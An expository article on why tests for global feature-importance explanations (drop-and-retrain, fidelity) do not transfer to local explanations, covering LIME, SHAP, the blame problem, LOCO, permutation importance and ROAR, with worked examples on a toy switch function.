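# Why evaluation methods for global explanations do not carry over to local explanations of black-box models

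## Global and local explanations, and why checking them is hard

A black-box model is a trained machine-learning model that people can query but whose outputs they cannot explain by inspecting it. Deep neural networks are the usual example, since millions of learned parameters contribute to every output. A model made of simple parts can also be opaque if it has enough of them. A person can follow one shallow decision tree, but LambdaMART, a widely used method for ranking search results, often adds up the outputs of hundreds. *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström) counts it as a black box for that reason. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain how such models produce their outputs.

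The most common kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the output. A feature may be a word in a message, a patch of an image or a column in a table. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts that a patient has flu. The attribution gives "sneeze" and "headache" positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one, and a doctor can compare these with medical knowledge of flu.

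A global explanation is one explanation for all instances, such as the weights of a linear regression, a single vector of importance scores, or a set of rules that imitates the whole model. A local explanation covers the model's prediction for one instance, and it may differ for every instance. The LambdaMART study gives an example that requires a local explanation. Someone types "Drake Love" into a music app, and Drake's song "Love All" receives a surprisingly low relevance score. A list of the features that matter most across all searches would not explain why this song scored low in this search. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Local explanations are also useful for a practical reason, since a complex model may have no global description short enough for anyone to read.

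### How LIME and SHAP produce a local explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), uses a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box. A global surrogate imitates the black box over the whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate around each instance and only has to query the black box to do so. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* illustrates the procedure with a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a deep decision tree classifies as spam with probability 0.99.

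1. Perturb the instance. LIME makes altered copies of the comment by deleting words at random. One copy reads "Christmas Song visit my ;)". Each copy becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every word that stays.
2. Query the model. The black box returns a spam probability for each copy. In the chapter's sample, copies that keep "channel!" get 0.99 and copies that lose it get 0.17.
3. Weight the copies by their closeness to the original. In the chapter the weight is the share of words kept, so a copy with six of the seven words counts 0.86 and a copy with four counts 0.57. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the instance x and the copy z, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
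4. Fit a sparse linear model g to the black box's answers. The fit minimises the sum over all copies of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where f is the black box and z′ is the row of ones and zeros. At most K features may have a non-zero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then compute the weights by least squares.
5. Read off the weights. Here "channel!" gets a large positive weight, while "visit" and the emoticon get zero.

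For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. For tables, it draws new values for each column from a normal distribution. The weakness is the kernel width σ, which Molnar knows of no good way to choose. For tables, LIME's Python code sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. In one of Molnar's examples, which has a single feature, changing the width can reverse the explanation of the same prediction.

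SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average prediction, which is the best guess before any feature of the instance is known. They then reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. Because the change can depend on the order, a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores therefore add up to the prediction for the instance minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are not guaranteed to do this, because its kernel and its penalty for complexity are rules of thumb. Exact SHAP scores require a calculation over every subset of features, so in practice programs estimate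 them from samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already explained single predictions in this way in 2010, according to a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### A function with a switch

A toy model small enough to understand completely illustrates the difference between global and local explanations. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs x1 if x3 = 1 and x2 if x3 = 0, so x3 acts as a switch between the other two features.

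At the instance (1, 0, 1), where x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the output is 1. Flipping x1 changes the output to 0. Flipping x3 does too, because the function then copies x2, which is 0. Flipping x2 has no effect. At (1, 1, 1) the output is again 1, but only flipping x1 changes it. Flipping x3 still makes the function copy x2, but x2 is now 1, so the output stays the same.

Flipping any one of the three features changes the output at exactly four of the eight possible instances. A global explanation that counts these changes would therefore score each feature at one half, which correctly describes the function as a whole. These scores don't fit any single instance, though, because at most two of the features matter at each one: flipping x2 has no effect when x3 = 1, and flipping x1 has no effect when x3 = 0.

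SHAP explains the same two instances differently. The average output is 1/2, so the scores in each row must add up to 1/2.

| Instance (x1, x2, x3) | Output | Flips that change the output | SHAP scores for x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | x1, x3 | 3/8, −1/8, 1/4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | x1 | 3/8, 1/8, 0 |

At (1, 0, 1), SHAP gives x2 a score of −1/8, though flipping x2 has no effect there. In three of the six possible orders, x2 comes before x3, and learning that x2 = 0 lowers the expected output by 1/4 because the switch, x3, might still select x2. In the other three, x3 = 1 is already known and x2 adds nothing, so the average is −1/8. Flipping x2 tests the effect of changing it while the rest of the instance stays fixed, whereas SHAP averages its contribution over the orders in which the values can become known. Even someone who knows the function exactly has to choose between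 these measures before calling a score wrong.

### No answer key

The obvious way to check a local explanation is to compare it with the correct one. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes a contradiction in this approach. Ideally, every instance would come with its true importance scores, but anyone who could extract those scores from the model would no longer have a black box and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had made the same point about human judges in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, arguing that people cannot tell whether an interpretation matches the model's reasoning, since if they understood the model they would not need the interpretation. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) also say that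 correct answers are missing because they require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

Taken literally, the argument is slightly too strong. Researchers cannot see a black box's reasons, but they can query it, and eight queries are enough to write down the whole switch function. With thirty binary features the full table would have more than a billion rows, yet a single extra query would still show whether a particular flip changes a given prediction. Researchers cannot obtain a complete list of correct scores, but they can check individual facts about the model's behaviour, and many of the tests they have proposed rely on such facts.

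The switch function illustrates another obstacle, which would remain even if the model were fully known. Scores depend on a convention about what the absence of a feature means. Sarpong and Commey show this by applying Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the instance, to the function x1 · x2 at the instance (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 with the baseline (0, 0), but the scores are 0 and 1 with the baseline (1, 0), and both results are valid relative to their baselines.

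Real explanations disagree in the same way, usually without indicating which convention a user should prefer. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict diabetes and applied four explanation methods to one positive prediction. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. A developer has to choose which explanation to show the patient, and the literature offers little guidance. Rawal and colleagues report that of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, one in three evaluated its method only with anecdotal evidence.

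### Faithful to the model, or true of the world

Most of these tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

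Conversely, it is easy to produce a faithful explanation that looks wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. An attribution that highlights the snow is faithful to this classifier, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who knows wolves.

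Faithfulness to the model also differs from truth about the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then computed Shapley scores in two ways. When the calculation treats unknown features as independent of the known ones, body mass index gets a score of zero. When the calculation respects the correlations in the data, body mass index gets credit because it is correlated with features that the model does use. That credit reflects a real pattern among the people in the survey, but it is false as a description of the model.

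Chen and colleagues do not call either version better in general. An applicant refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, and in their experiment on lending data, the scores that ignore correlations were far more useful for lowering the predicted risk of default. A biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug cares little about any particular model, and in a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the scores that account for correlations identified more of the causal genes. So the two aims can require different scores, even for the same model and data. A test of faithfulness must compare the explanation with the model, even where the model is wrong about the world. An evaluator who checks explanations against known facts about the data can end up penalising the faithful ones.

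### The blame problem

Suppose someone trains a neural network on data from the switch function, and an explanation method gives x2 the highest score at (1, 0, 1). The score alone is not enough to tell whether the method failed or the network learned the function badly and does rely on x2 there, in which case the explanation is correct.

Akhavan Rahnama calls this uncertainty the blame problem. When a local explanation gets a poor result, either the explanation or the black-box model may be at fault. The paper's conclusion includes human subjects as another possible cause, since people who misunderstand the task or the data can also lower a score. More generally, a bad score may be the fault of the explanation or of something else in the test.

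The name was new in 2023. The paper also says that, to its author's knowledge, no earlier study had highlighted the problem. That claim is hard to sustain, because Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already raised the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients. No empirical test they could think of distinguished between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they designed their method from axioms rather than relying on such tests. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) cites them and repeats the point.

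The same doubt applies to explanations that look right. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a picture "bird" and a heatmap meant to show which regions led to that label. A sensible-looking heatmap may faithfully explain a sound model, or it may misrepresent a flawed one and lead the viewer to trust both.

### The claim about the older tests

Before local explanations became popular, researchers had two ways to test global ones. They could remove a feature from the whole dataset, retrain the model and check whether the loss of accuracy matched the feature's score. If the explanation was a set of rules used as a surrogate for the model, they could measure its fidelity, which is the agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's on a stated set of inputs. Akhavan Rahnama claims that neither test can be applied directly to local explanations, and gives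 a separate reason for each.

Dropping features and retraining the model does not carry over to local explanations because they can differ for every instance, so there is no one set of features to drop from the whole dataset. In the switch function, the unneeded feature is x2 at (1, 0, 1) and x1 at (0, 1, 0). Researchers can remove different features from different instances and then retrain, but Akhavan Rahnama argues that this is no longer a controlled experiment, because the outcome can depend on what replaces the removed values and on new correlations among the replacements.

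The argument against using fidelity to evaluate local explanations is that the local surrogate and the black box learn from different data and labels. LIME fits its linear model to altered copies of one instance, labelled with the black box's outputs, while the black box learned from the original data and labels.

The paper makes both arguments in two paragraphs and tests neither experimentally. Much depends on what it means by "directly". LIME's fitting step already minimises a weighted disagreement between surrogate and black box, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the surrogate's fit as an estimate of its faithfulness, so the claim cannot mean that fidelity is undefined for a local surrogate. A difference in training data also does not imply that two models' outputs cannot be compared on the same inputs. Whether either reason rules out its test depends on what the test measured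 in the global case.

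## Dropping a feature and retraining to test a global explanation

To score a feature by dropping it, an evaluator trains a model on all the features and measures its accuracy on test data. The evaluator then deletes that feature's column from the training and test data, trains again from scratch, and measures the accuracy of the new model. The feature's importance is the accuracy lost:

importance of feature j = accuracy of the model trained on all features − accuracy of the model retrained without feature j

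Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input feature. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) proposed it under that name in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, using prediction error instead of accuracy.

Akhavan Rahnama cites *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) for the test that requires a global explanation's scores to equal these differences. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou use retraining to calculate importance, not to check scores obtained another way. An evaluator who uses retraining as a test is therefore treating one importance measure as the reference for all the others.

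On the switch function, a model trained on all three features reaches 100% accuracy. Without x1, the retrained model is still correct whenever x3 = 0, because the output is then x2. When x3 = 1, it is correct only half the time, by chance, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Dropping x2 also gives 75%, with the two cases swapped. Without x3, the model is correct whenever x1 and x2 agree and half the time when they differ, so its accuracy is again 75%. Each feature therefore scores 25 percentage points, the drop in accuracy when it is removed.

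Counting flips also ranked the three features equally, but it gave each a score of one half, while the loss of accuracy was one quarter. The loss of accuracy is smaller because a model that has to guess is still right half the time. A test of strict equality would reject the flip-based explanation only because it uses a different unit, so comparing rankings or proportions makes more sense.

### Why it resembles a controlled experiment

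Akhavan Rahnama calls the method imperfect but accepts it as a controlled experiment. Both models use the same algorithm, rows, labels, and split into training and test data. The only difference is that the new model's data lack one column. Because that column is missing from every row, the test data still resemble the training data, and the new model never receives a placeholder value that was absent from training.

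The control is incomplete. Training a neural network twice on identical data can give slightly different accuracies, so one run per feature may not be enough. Deleting a column also leaves the algorithm with fewer inputs to fit. To avoid this, Mentch and Hooker, in earlier work on random forests (averages of many decision trees), shuffled the column before retraining, which destroys its link to the output but keeps the number of inputs the same.

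Another drawback is the amount of computation, since every feature needs its own retrained model. According to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, this becomes a problem with many features and slow learning algorithms. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes a way to avoid retraining for ensembles whose members each learn from a random subset of rows and columns. Averaging the members trained without feature j gives the model without j. This does not help someone whose black box is a single large network.

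When features are independent, the measure can work well. Lei and colleagues simulated 200 observations of 500 independent variables, of which only five affected the outcome. Lasso selected 17 variables, including all five. The LOCO intervals for those five were well above zero, while the intervals for the other 12 were close to zero.

### What the score measures

The black box affects the scores only through its accuracy, which is the same for every feature, so the ranking of the features depends entirely on the retrained models. Another black box with the same accuracy would get the same scores, even if it relied on different features.

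Suppose training on the switch data goes wrong and the black box learns to output x1 every time. It is right on six of the eight instances, or 75%. Only x1 affects its output, so a faithful global explanation gives x1 all the credit. If retraining without x1 goes well, the new model uses x2 and x3 and also reaches 75%. Accuracy does not drop, so the test gives x1 a score of zero. The test rejects the faithful explanation because of a fault in the model, which is the blame problem in a global setting.

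The score measures how much a feature helps the learning algorithm predict the labels when all the other features are available. In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) call this "model necessity" and distinguish it from "predictive sensitivity", which is how much a fitted model's predictions worsen when someone disturbs the feature.

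*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) instead describes the score as a feature's importance to the specific trained model, on the grounds that the comparison starts from that model. The failed switch model is a counterexample, since it depends completely on x1, yet x1 scores zero. Hooker and colleagues explicitly aim to estimate what the same calculation would give for the true relationship in the data. They contrast this with a "model audit", which takes a fitted model as fixed and summarises its behaviour. Checking whether an explanation is faithful to a black box is a model audit.

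### Two copies of one feature

The two questions differ most when features duplicate each other. If the switch data had a fourth column, x4, equal to x1 in every row, a model retrained without x1 could use x4 instead and stay at 100%. A model retrained without x4 could likewise use x1. Both features would score zero, while x2 and x3 would still score 25 points each.

Suppose one black box uses x1 but not x4, and another uses x4 but not x1. They give the same output for every row that can occur in the data, so drop-and-retrain gives them identical scores, even though faithful explanations of the two would have to differ.

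Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, accept a zero in such cases as technically correct, because the feature really is dispensable. Their worry is that a user will conclude that the prediction does not depend on it. Partial duplication causes a milder version of the same problem. For a linear model with squared error, they show that the LOCO score is

β_j² · E[(X_j − ν_j)²]

where β_j is the feature's coefficient, ν_j is the best prediction of the feature from all the others, and E denotes the average over the data. The second factor is the part of the feature that the others cannot supply, and for an exact copy it is zero.

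Dropping a feature and retraining can misrank the coefficients of a linear regression, even though they describe the model exactly and are about as good as global explanations get. Suppose a feature has coefficient 2 and variance 1, and the other features predict 90% of that variance. Its score is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. An independent feature with the same variance but a coefficient of only 1 scores higher, at 1. Bladen and colleagues derive a similar rule for features that all overlap to the same degree. On a square-root scale, the score is roughly β_j(1 − Δ), where Δ runs from 0 for independent features to 1 for identical ones. They report that their linear results also approximate random forests reasonably well.

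Several remedies partly solve this problem. Hooker and colleagues recommend dropping correlated features together. In the switch data, dropping x1 and x4 together causes a 25-point drop in performance, so the evaluator learns that their shared information matters, but not which copy the black box uses. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to divide the score by its second factor, which recovers β_j² in a linear model but gives zero divided by zero for an exact copy. Shapley values computed from retrained models split the credit between copies, which avoids the misleading zeros but also gives credit to a copy that the black box does not use.

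### Shuffling a column without retraining

Instead of retraining, an evaluator could keep the black box and shuffle one feature's column in the data. The feature's score is the loss of accuracy on the shuffled rows. This method, permute-and-predict, goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests. It takes little compute and queries the model that needs explaining.

Hooker and colleagues argue that permutation importance is misleading when features are correlated, because shuffling one column produces rows unlike any in the training data. If the data has columns for gender and pregnancy, for example, shuffling one of them means the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The importance score then depends heavily on how the model extrapolates to these rows.

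They demonstrated the effect with ten features and a known linear formula. The coefficients of x1 to x5 were all 1, and those of x6 to x10 were 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 simulated observations and averaged the importance ranks over repeated runs. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in order of their coefficients. They then gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. Linear regression kept the correct order because a straight line extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

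A smaller experiment shows how this happens in a forest. The output was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed x1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree predicted the average from a neighbouring region, and which region it used depended on its splits. The forest's predictions there varied with x2 as well, so shuffling x2 made it look important. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead varied widely from one training run to the next.

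Hooker and colleagues compared four alternatives:

- dropping the column and retraining
- shuffling the column and retraining
- replacing the column with random values that still fit the other features, without retraining
- making the same replacement and retraining

In theory, all four methods estimate the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without the feature, under squared error. They also ranked the features similarly in simulations with 200 observations. All of them lowered the ranks of x1 and x2 when the two were correlated, which Hooker and colleagues call the compensation effect. Judged against the true coefficients, then, permute-and-predict overrates correlated features, while retraining underrates them.

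The choice also changed how temperature ranked in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. A random forest's standard permutation score ranked temperature as important, but temperature ranked quite low when its values were shuffled and the forest was retrained. An analyst who used the permutation score to select features might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have made later analysis worse.

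Retraining after shuffling a feature can also make features that add no information look important too often. Hooker and colleagues added noise features, each correlated with one of the ten real features but with no further information about the output. A significance test at the 5% level should find such features important in about 5% of trials. With shuffling and retraining, the rate was well above 5% in many settings, especially with many noise features. It stayed near 5% when the replacement values preserved the correlations with the other features, so Hooker and colleagues regard replacing values this way and then retraining as essentially the gold standard.

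Dropping a feature and retraining is a gold standard for learning about the data, but the case against permute-and-predict is weaker when the goal is to audit a model. If a forest responds to x2 in regions without data, a score that reflects this is accurate about the forest, even if it is misleading about the world. Hooker and colleagues accept that whether such a score is appropriate for a fixed function depends on the application. The evaluator has to choose between querying the right model at unrealistic inputs and changing the model to keep the inputs realistic.

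Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, try to avoid both problems. One of their methods puts every feature on a normal scale, predicts each feature from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors before converting back. This keeps the altered rows close to the real data and uses the original model. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the correlations fit a particular model. This method also fails when one feature exactly copies another. If x4 always equals x1, there are no prediction errors to shuffle, so x1 scores zero whether or not the model uses it.

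### Making the test local

Suppose a local explanation of the prediction at (1, 0, 1) ranks x1 first, and an evaluator checks this by removing x1 and retraining. Deleting the column from every row lowers accuracy by 25 points, as before. The drop would be the same for an explanation of the prediction at (0, 1, 0), where x1 has no effect, because it is measured over the whole dataset.

The evaluator could remove x1 from one row only, but would have to put another value in its place, because a table cannot have a column missing from a single row. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 copies of each of the eight instances, and the evaluator changes x1 from 1 to 0 in one copy of (1, 0, 1), leaving its label at 1. The retrained model still has 999 unaltered copies of (1, 0, 1), and the altered row is outnumbered by the 1,000 original copies of (0, 0, 1), which have the label 0. An ordinary learning algorithm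 gives the same predictions as before, and masking x2 or x3 instead makes no difference either. The predictions might change if the dataset were tiny or the model memorised single rows, but the change would measure the influence of one training example, not the features behind a prediction.

A better approach is to delete the column everywhere but compare the two models at one instance. Lei and colleagues proposed exactly this as a local version of LOCO. For an instance x with true outcome y, the score of feature j is the increase in error:

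Δ_j(x, y) = |y − μ₋ⱼ(x)| − |y − μ(x)|

Here μ is the model trained on all features and μ₋ⱼ is the model retrained without feature j. At (1, 0, 1) the true output of the switch function is 1, and the full model predicts 1 with probability 1. Without x1, the retrained model receives only x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, so it predicts 1 with probability 0.5 and the error rises by 0.5. Without x2, it still has x1 and the switch x3, so the error does not change. Without x3, it lacks the switch that selects between x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the error again rises by 0.5.

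| Feature left out | Score at (1, 0, 1) | Score at (1, 1, 1) | Score at (1, 0, 1) when x4 copies x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x4 | – | – | 0 |

In the first two columns of scores, the non-zero entries belong to exactly the features whose flips change the output. This is because, when the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a model without feature j can do no better than average the outputs for feature j's two possible values. One of these is the output at the instance, and the other is the output after the flip.

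Lei and colleagues tested the local version on 1,000 simulated observations with six features. Three had an effect, and two of those mattered only over half of their range. Because the true outcome of a new instance is unknown, the method gives an interval for each score. Many intervals for the three features that had an effect lay above zero, precisely where those features affected the outcome. The intervals for the other three all contained zero. This is encouraging, but the six features were independent. The intervals are also guaranteed to contain the true scores only on average over instances, and Lei and colleagues say one can interpret the intervals "loosely" as local statements.

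LOCO therefore answers Akhavan Rahnama's objection to dropping features, since retraining once per feature is enough to give every instance its own scores.

The last column of the table illustrates a more serious objection. When x4 copies x1, the score for x1 at (1, 0, 1) falls to zero because the retrained model uses x4 instead. The original model may have used only x1, in which case flipping x1 would still change its output, and an evaluator who trusted LOCO would reject a correct explanation. As in the global test, the original model affects only one term of the formula, and that term is the same for every feature. Retraining is a flawed test of faithfulness, even for global explanations, because it replaces the model being examined.

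LOCO also scores features one at a time and doesn't use the local explanations. Researchers can test the rankings in those explanations directly with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes from each row the features that row's explanation ranks highest, then retrains the model on the altered dataset.

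## Removing different features from each instance and retraining

A quick way to test local explanations of an image classifier is to blank out the pixels they rank as most important in each image and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But the classifier wasn't trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so its accuracy may fall because the inputs differ from its training data, whether or not those pixels mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, which avoids this problem by training a new model on images with blanked-out pixels. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker who studied permutation with Mentch and Zhou.)

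1. Train a model on the original data and compute an explanation for every instance in the training and test sets.
2. Rank the features within each instance by their scores.
3. Replace the top fraction t of each instance's features with a fixed value. For photographs, this is the average of each colour channel.
4. Train a new model from random starting weights on the altered training set, keeping the original labels.
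5. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test set, then repeat for other values of t.

An explanation method scores better when the retrained model is less accurate, because the method's top-ranked features evidently held information that the retrained model could not learn from the rest. A method that explains the original model should score better than both a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the image without using the model.

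### A trial with 16 features

Sara Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, generated by the formula

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

where the label is 1 if z > 0. The values z, η and ε are random and change from instance to instance, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any trace of z. They fitted a linear model by least squares and compared the correct ranking of the features with a random one and an exactly inverted one.

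In the older test, which does not retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly even under the inverted ranking, which made the worst possible explanation look good. With ROAR, which does retrain it, accuracy did not fall under the inverted ranking until all 12 uninformative features, or 75% of the total, had been removed, so the test correctly identified the ranking as bad.

However, the formula allows a less favourable reading. Every feature contains the noise η, which is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a linear model can use the "uninformative" features to cancel it. In a simplified version with two features, x1 = z/10 + η and x2 = η, the best linear model subtracts x2 from x1. Although x2 alone contains no information about the label, this model's output is almost pure noise without it. So at least part of the fall in accuracy without retraining probably occurred because the fitted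 model relied on the removed features. A retrained model does not need them, because the four informative features contain η in different proportions and are enough to cancel it. The "correct" ranking in this trial was therefore correct about the data but not necessarily faithful to the model.

### Results on photographs

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, and three collections of photographs: ImageNet (everyday objects and animals), Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). Sara Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 explanation methods at five fractions of pixels, from 10% to 90%. They also ran the reverse test, Keep And Retrain (KAR), which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation method. The two tests together produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total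 of 2,700 training runs.

Networks need very few pixels to classify images. ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a retrained network still reached 63.53%, while the original network fell to 0.5%. Most of the accuracy lost in the older test, without retraining, was therefore lost because the inputs were unlike the training images.

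Three basic methods did no better than the random control: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backprop. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in each pixel affects the output, and guided backprop is a variant of it that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies when only 10% of the pixels remain.

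| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.41% | 53.38% |

Widely used explanations seemed worthless in the left column. In the right column the order reverses, with guided backprop first and VarGrad last, ten points below random. Sara Hooker and colleagues trusted removal more because keeping produced a narrower range of accuracies, which they took to mean that it discriminated poorly between methods, but a narrow range would not explain the reversal.

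### Why the experiment is no longer controlled

Comparing ROAR with dropping a column illustrates Akhavan Rahnama's objection to ROAR. A dropped column is missing from every row, so its absence carries no information. ROAR removes different features from each row, based on an explanation that depends on the input and usually on the predicted class. The pattern of gaps therefore adds new information to the dataset, which the retrained model can learn from.

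Sarpong and Commey nevertheless consider ROAR one of the more defensible criteria of faithfulness, because retraining controls for the shift to unfamiliar inputs. It does, but the retrained model is not the one being explained. A NeurIPS review of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) raised this point before publication, using the example of a dataset of handwritten digits in which decoy pixels in the corner also reveal the digit. Suppose a network reads only the corner, and a faithful explanation highlights the corner. When ROAR blanks out the corner and retrains, the new network learns to read the digit itself, and accuracy stays high. The faithful explanation then gets a bad score because the original model was flawed.

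Sara Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations, but they defend the method by considering what each outcome could mean. If accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, the original model may not have used those inputs, in which case ROAR is right to give the explanations a poor score. Alternatively, other inputs may duplicate the same information. Accuracy should then fall sharply once the last duplicate is removed, which is why they measure it after removing several different fractions of the inputs.

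Showing that pixels are informative does not show that they are informative to the original model, because accuracy after retraining depends on what any network of that type can learn from the remaining pixels. A faithful explanation of the corner-reading network can still score badly when accuracy is measured at more fractions, because it gives the digit no importance and so need not rank the digit's pixels ahead of the blank background.

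They also exclude algorithms that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump, which is a tree with a single split. A random ranking can outscore the best possible one for these algorithms. They advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining or recomputing the explanations after every retraining, but consider neither necessary for deep networks, where every input can contribute. However, the corner-reading network is a deep network that ignores most of its input. An evaluator who knew in advance which inputs a black box ignores would also need an explanation much less.

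Even a perfect version of the test could not show whether any single explanation is good. ImageNet has 50,000 test photographs. If a better explanation of one of them changed the retrained network's answer for that photograph, accuracy would change by 0.002 percentage points, far less than the difference between two training runs. ROAR compares explanation methods over a whole dataset, so someone deciding whether to trust the explanation of one medical diagnosis would learn only how well the method does on average.

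### Reading the label from the gaps

The switch function shows how much a retrained model can learn from which features were removed. Suppose an explanation method ranks x1 first whenever the output is 1, and x2 first whenever the output is 0. The top-ranked feature is the one the function copies in four of the eight instances. In the other four, flipping the top-ranked feature does not change the output.

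The evaluator replaces each row's top feature with that feature's mean, 1/2. Since the real values are all 0 or 1, a value of 1/2 shows which feature is missing. The label is 1 whenever x1 is missing and 0 whenever x2 is missing, so the retrained model can predict every label from the missing feature alone. Its 100% accuracy is the worst possible score for the explanation under removal. If the evaluator keeps the top feature instead, the retrained model can predict every label from which feature remains, and 100% is the best possible score.

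A truthful method would rank the copied feature first, which is x1 when x3 = 1 and x2 when x3 = 0. Removing that feature leaves x3 and a feature that doesn't affect the output, so the new model's accuracy falls to chance, 50%. The pattern of missing features reveals only the value of x3, which the model already has as an input.

| Top-ranked feature | Accuracy after removing it | Accuracy after keeping only it |
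|---|---|---|
| x1 if the output is 1, x2 if it is 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The copied feature | 50% | 100% |
| Chosen at random | 75% | 67% |

Keeping features does not distinguish the truthful ranking from the one that only reveals the label. Removing features does, but the size of the difference depends on the replacement value. If the evaluator fills the gaps with 0 instead of 1/2, some gaps look like real values, and the label-revealing ranking scores 87.5% while the truthful ranking stays at 50%.

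A learned explanation method can encode the class in its choice of features, even if nobody designed it to. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks the important features of each instance, and a predictor predicts the class from those features. They trained one such method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still reached 96% accuracy. One pixel cannot show which digit someone wrote, so the selector had classified the image itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues point out that the model retrained in ROAR can learn these codes as well.

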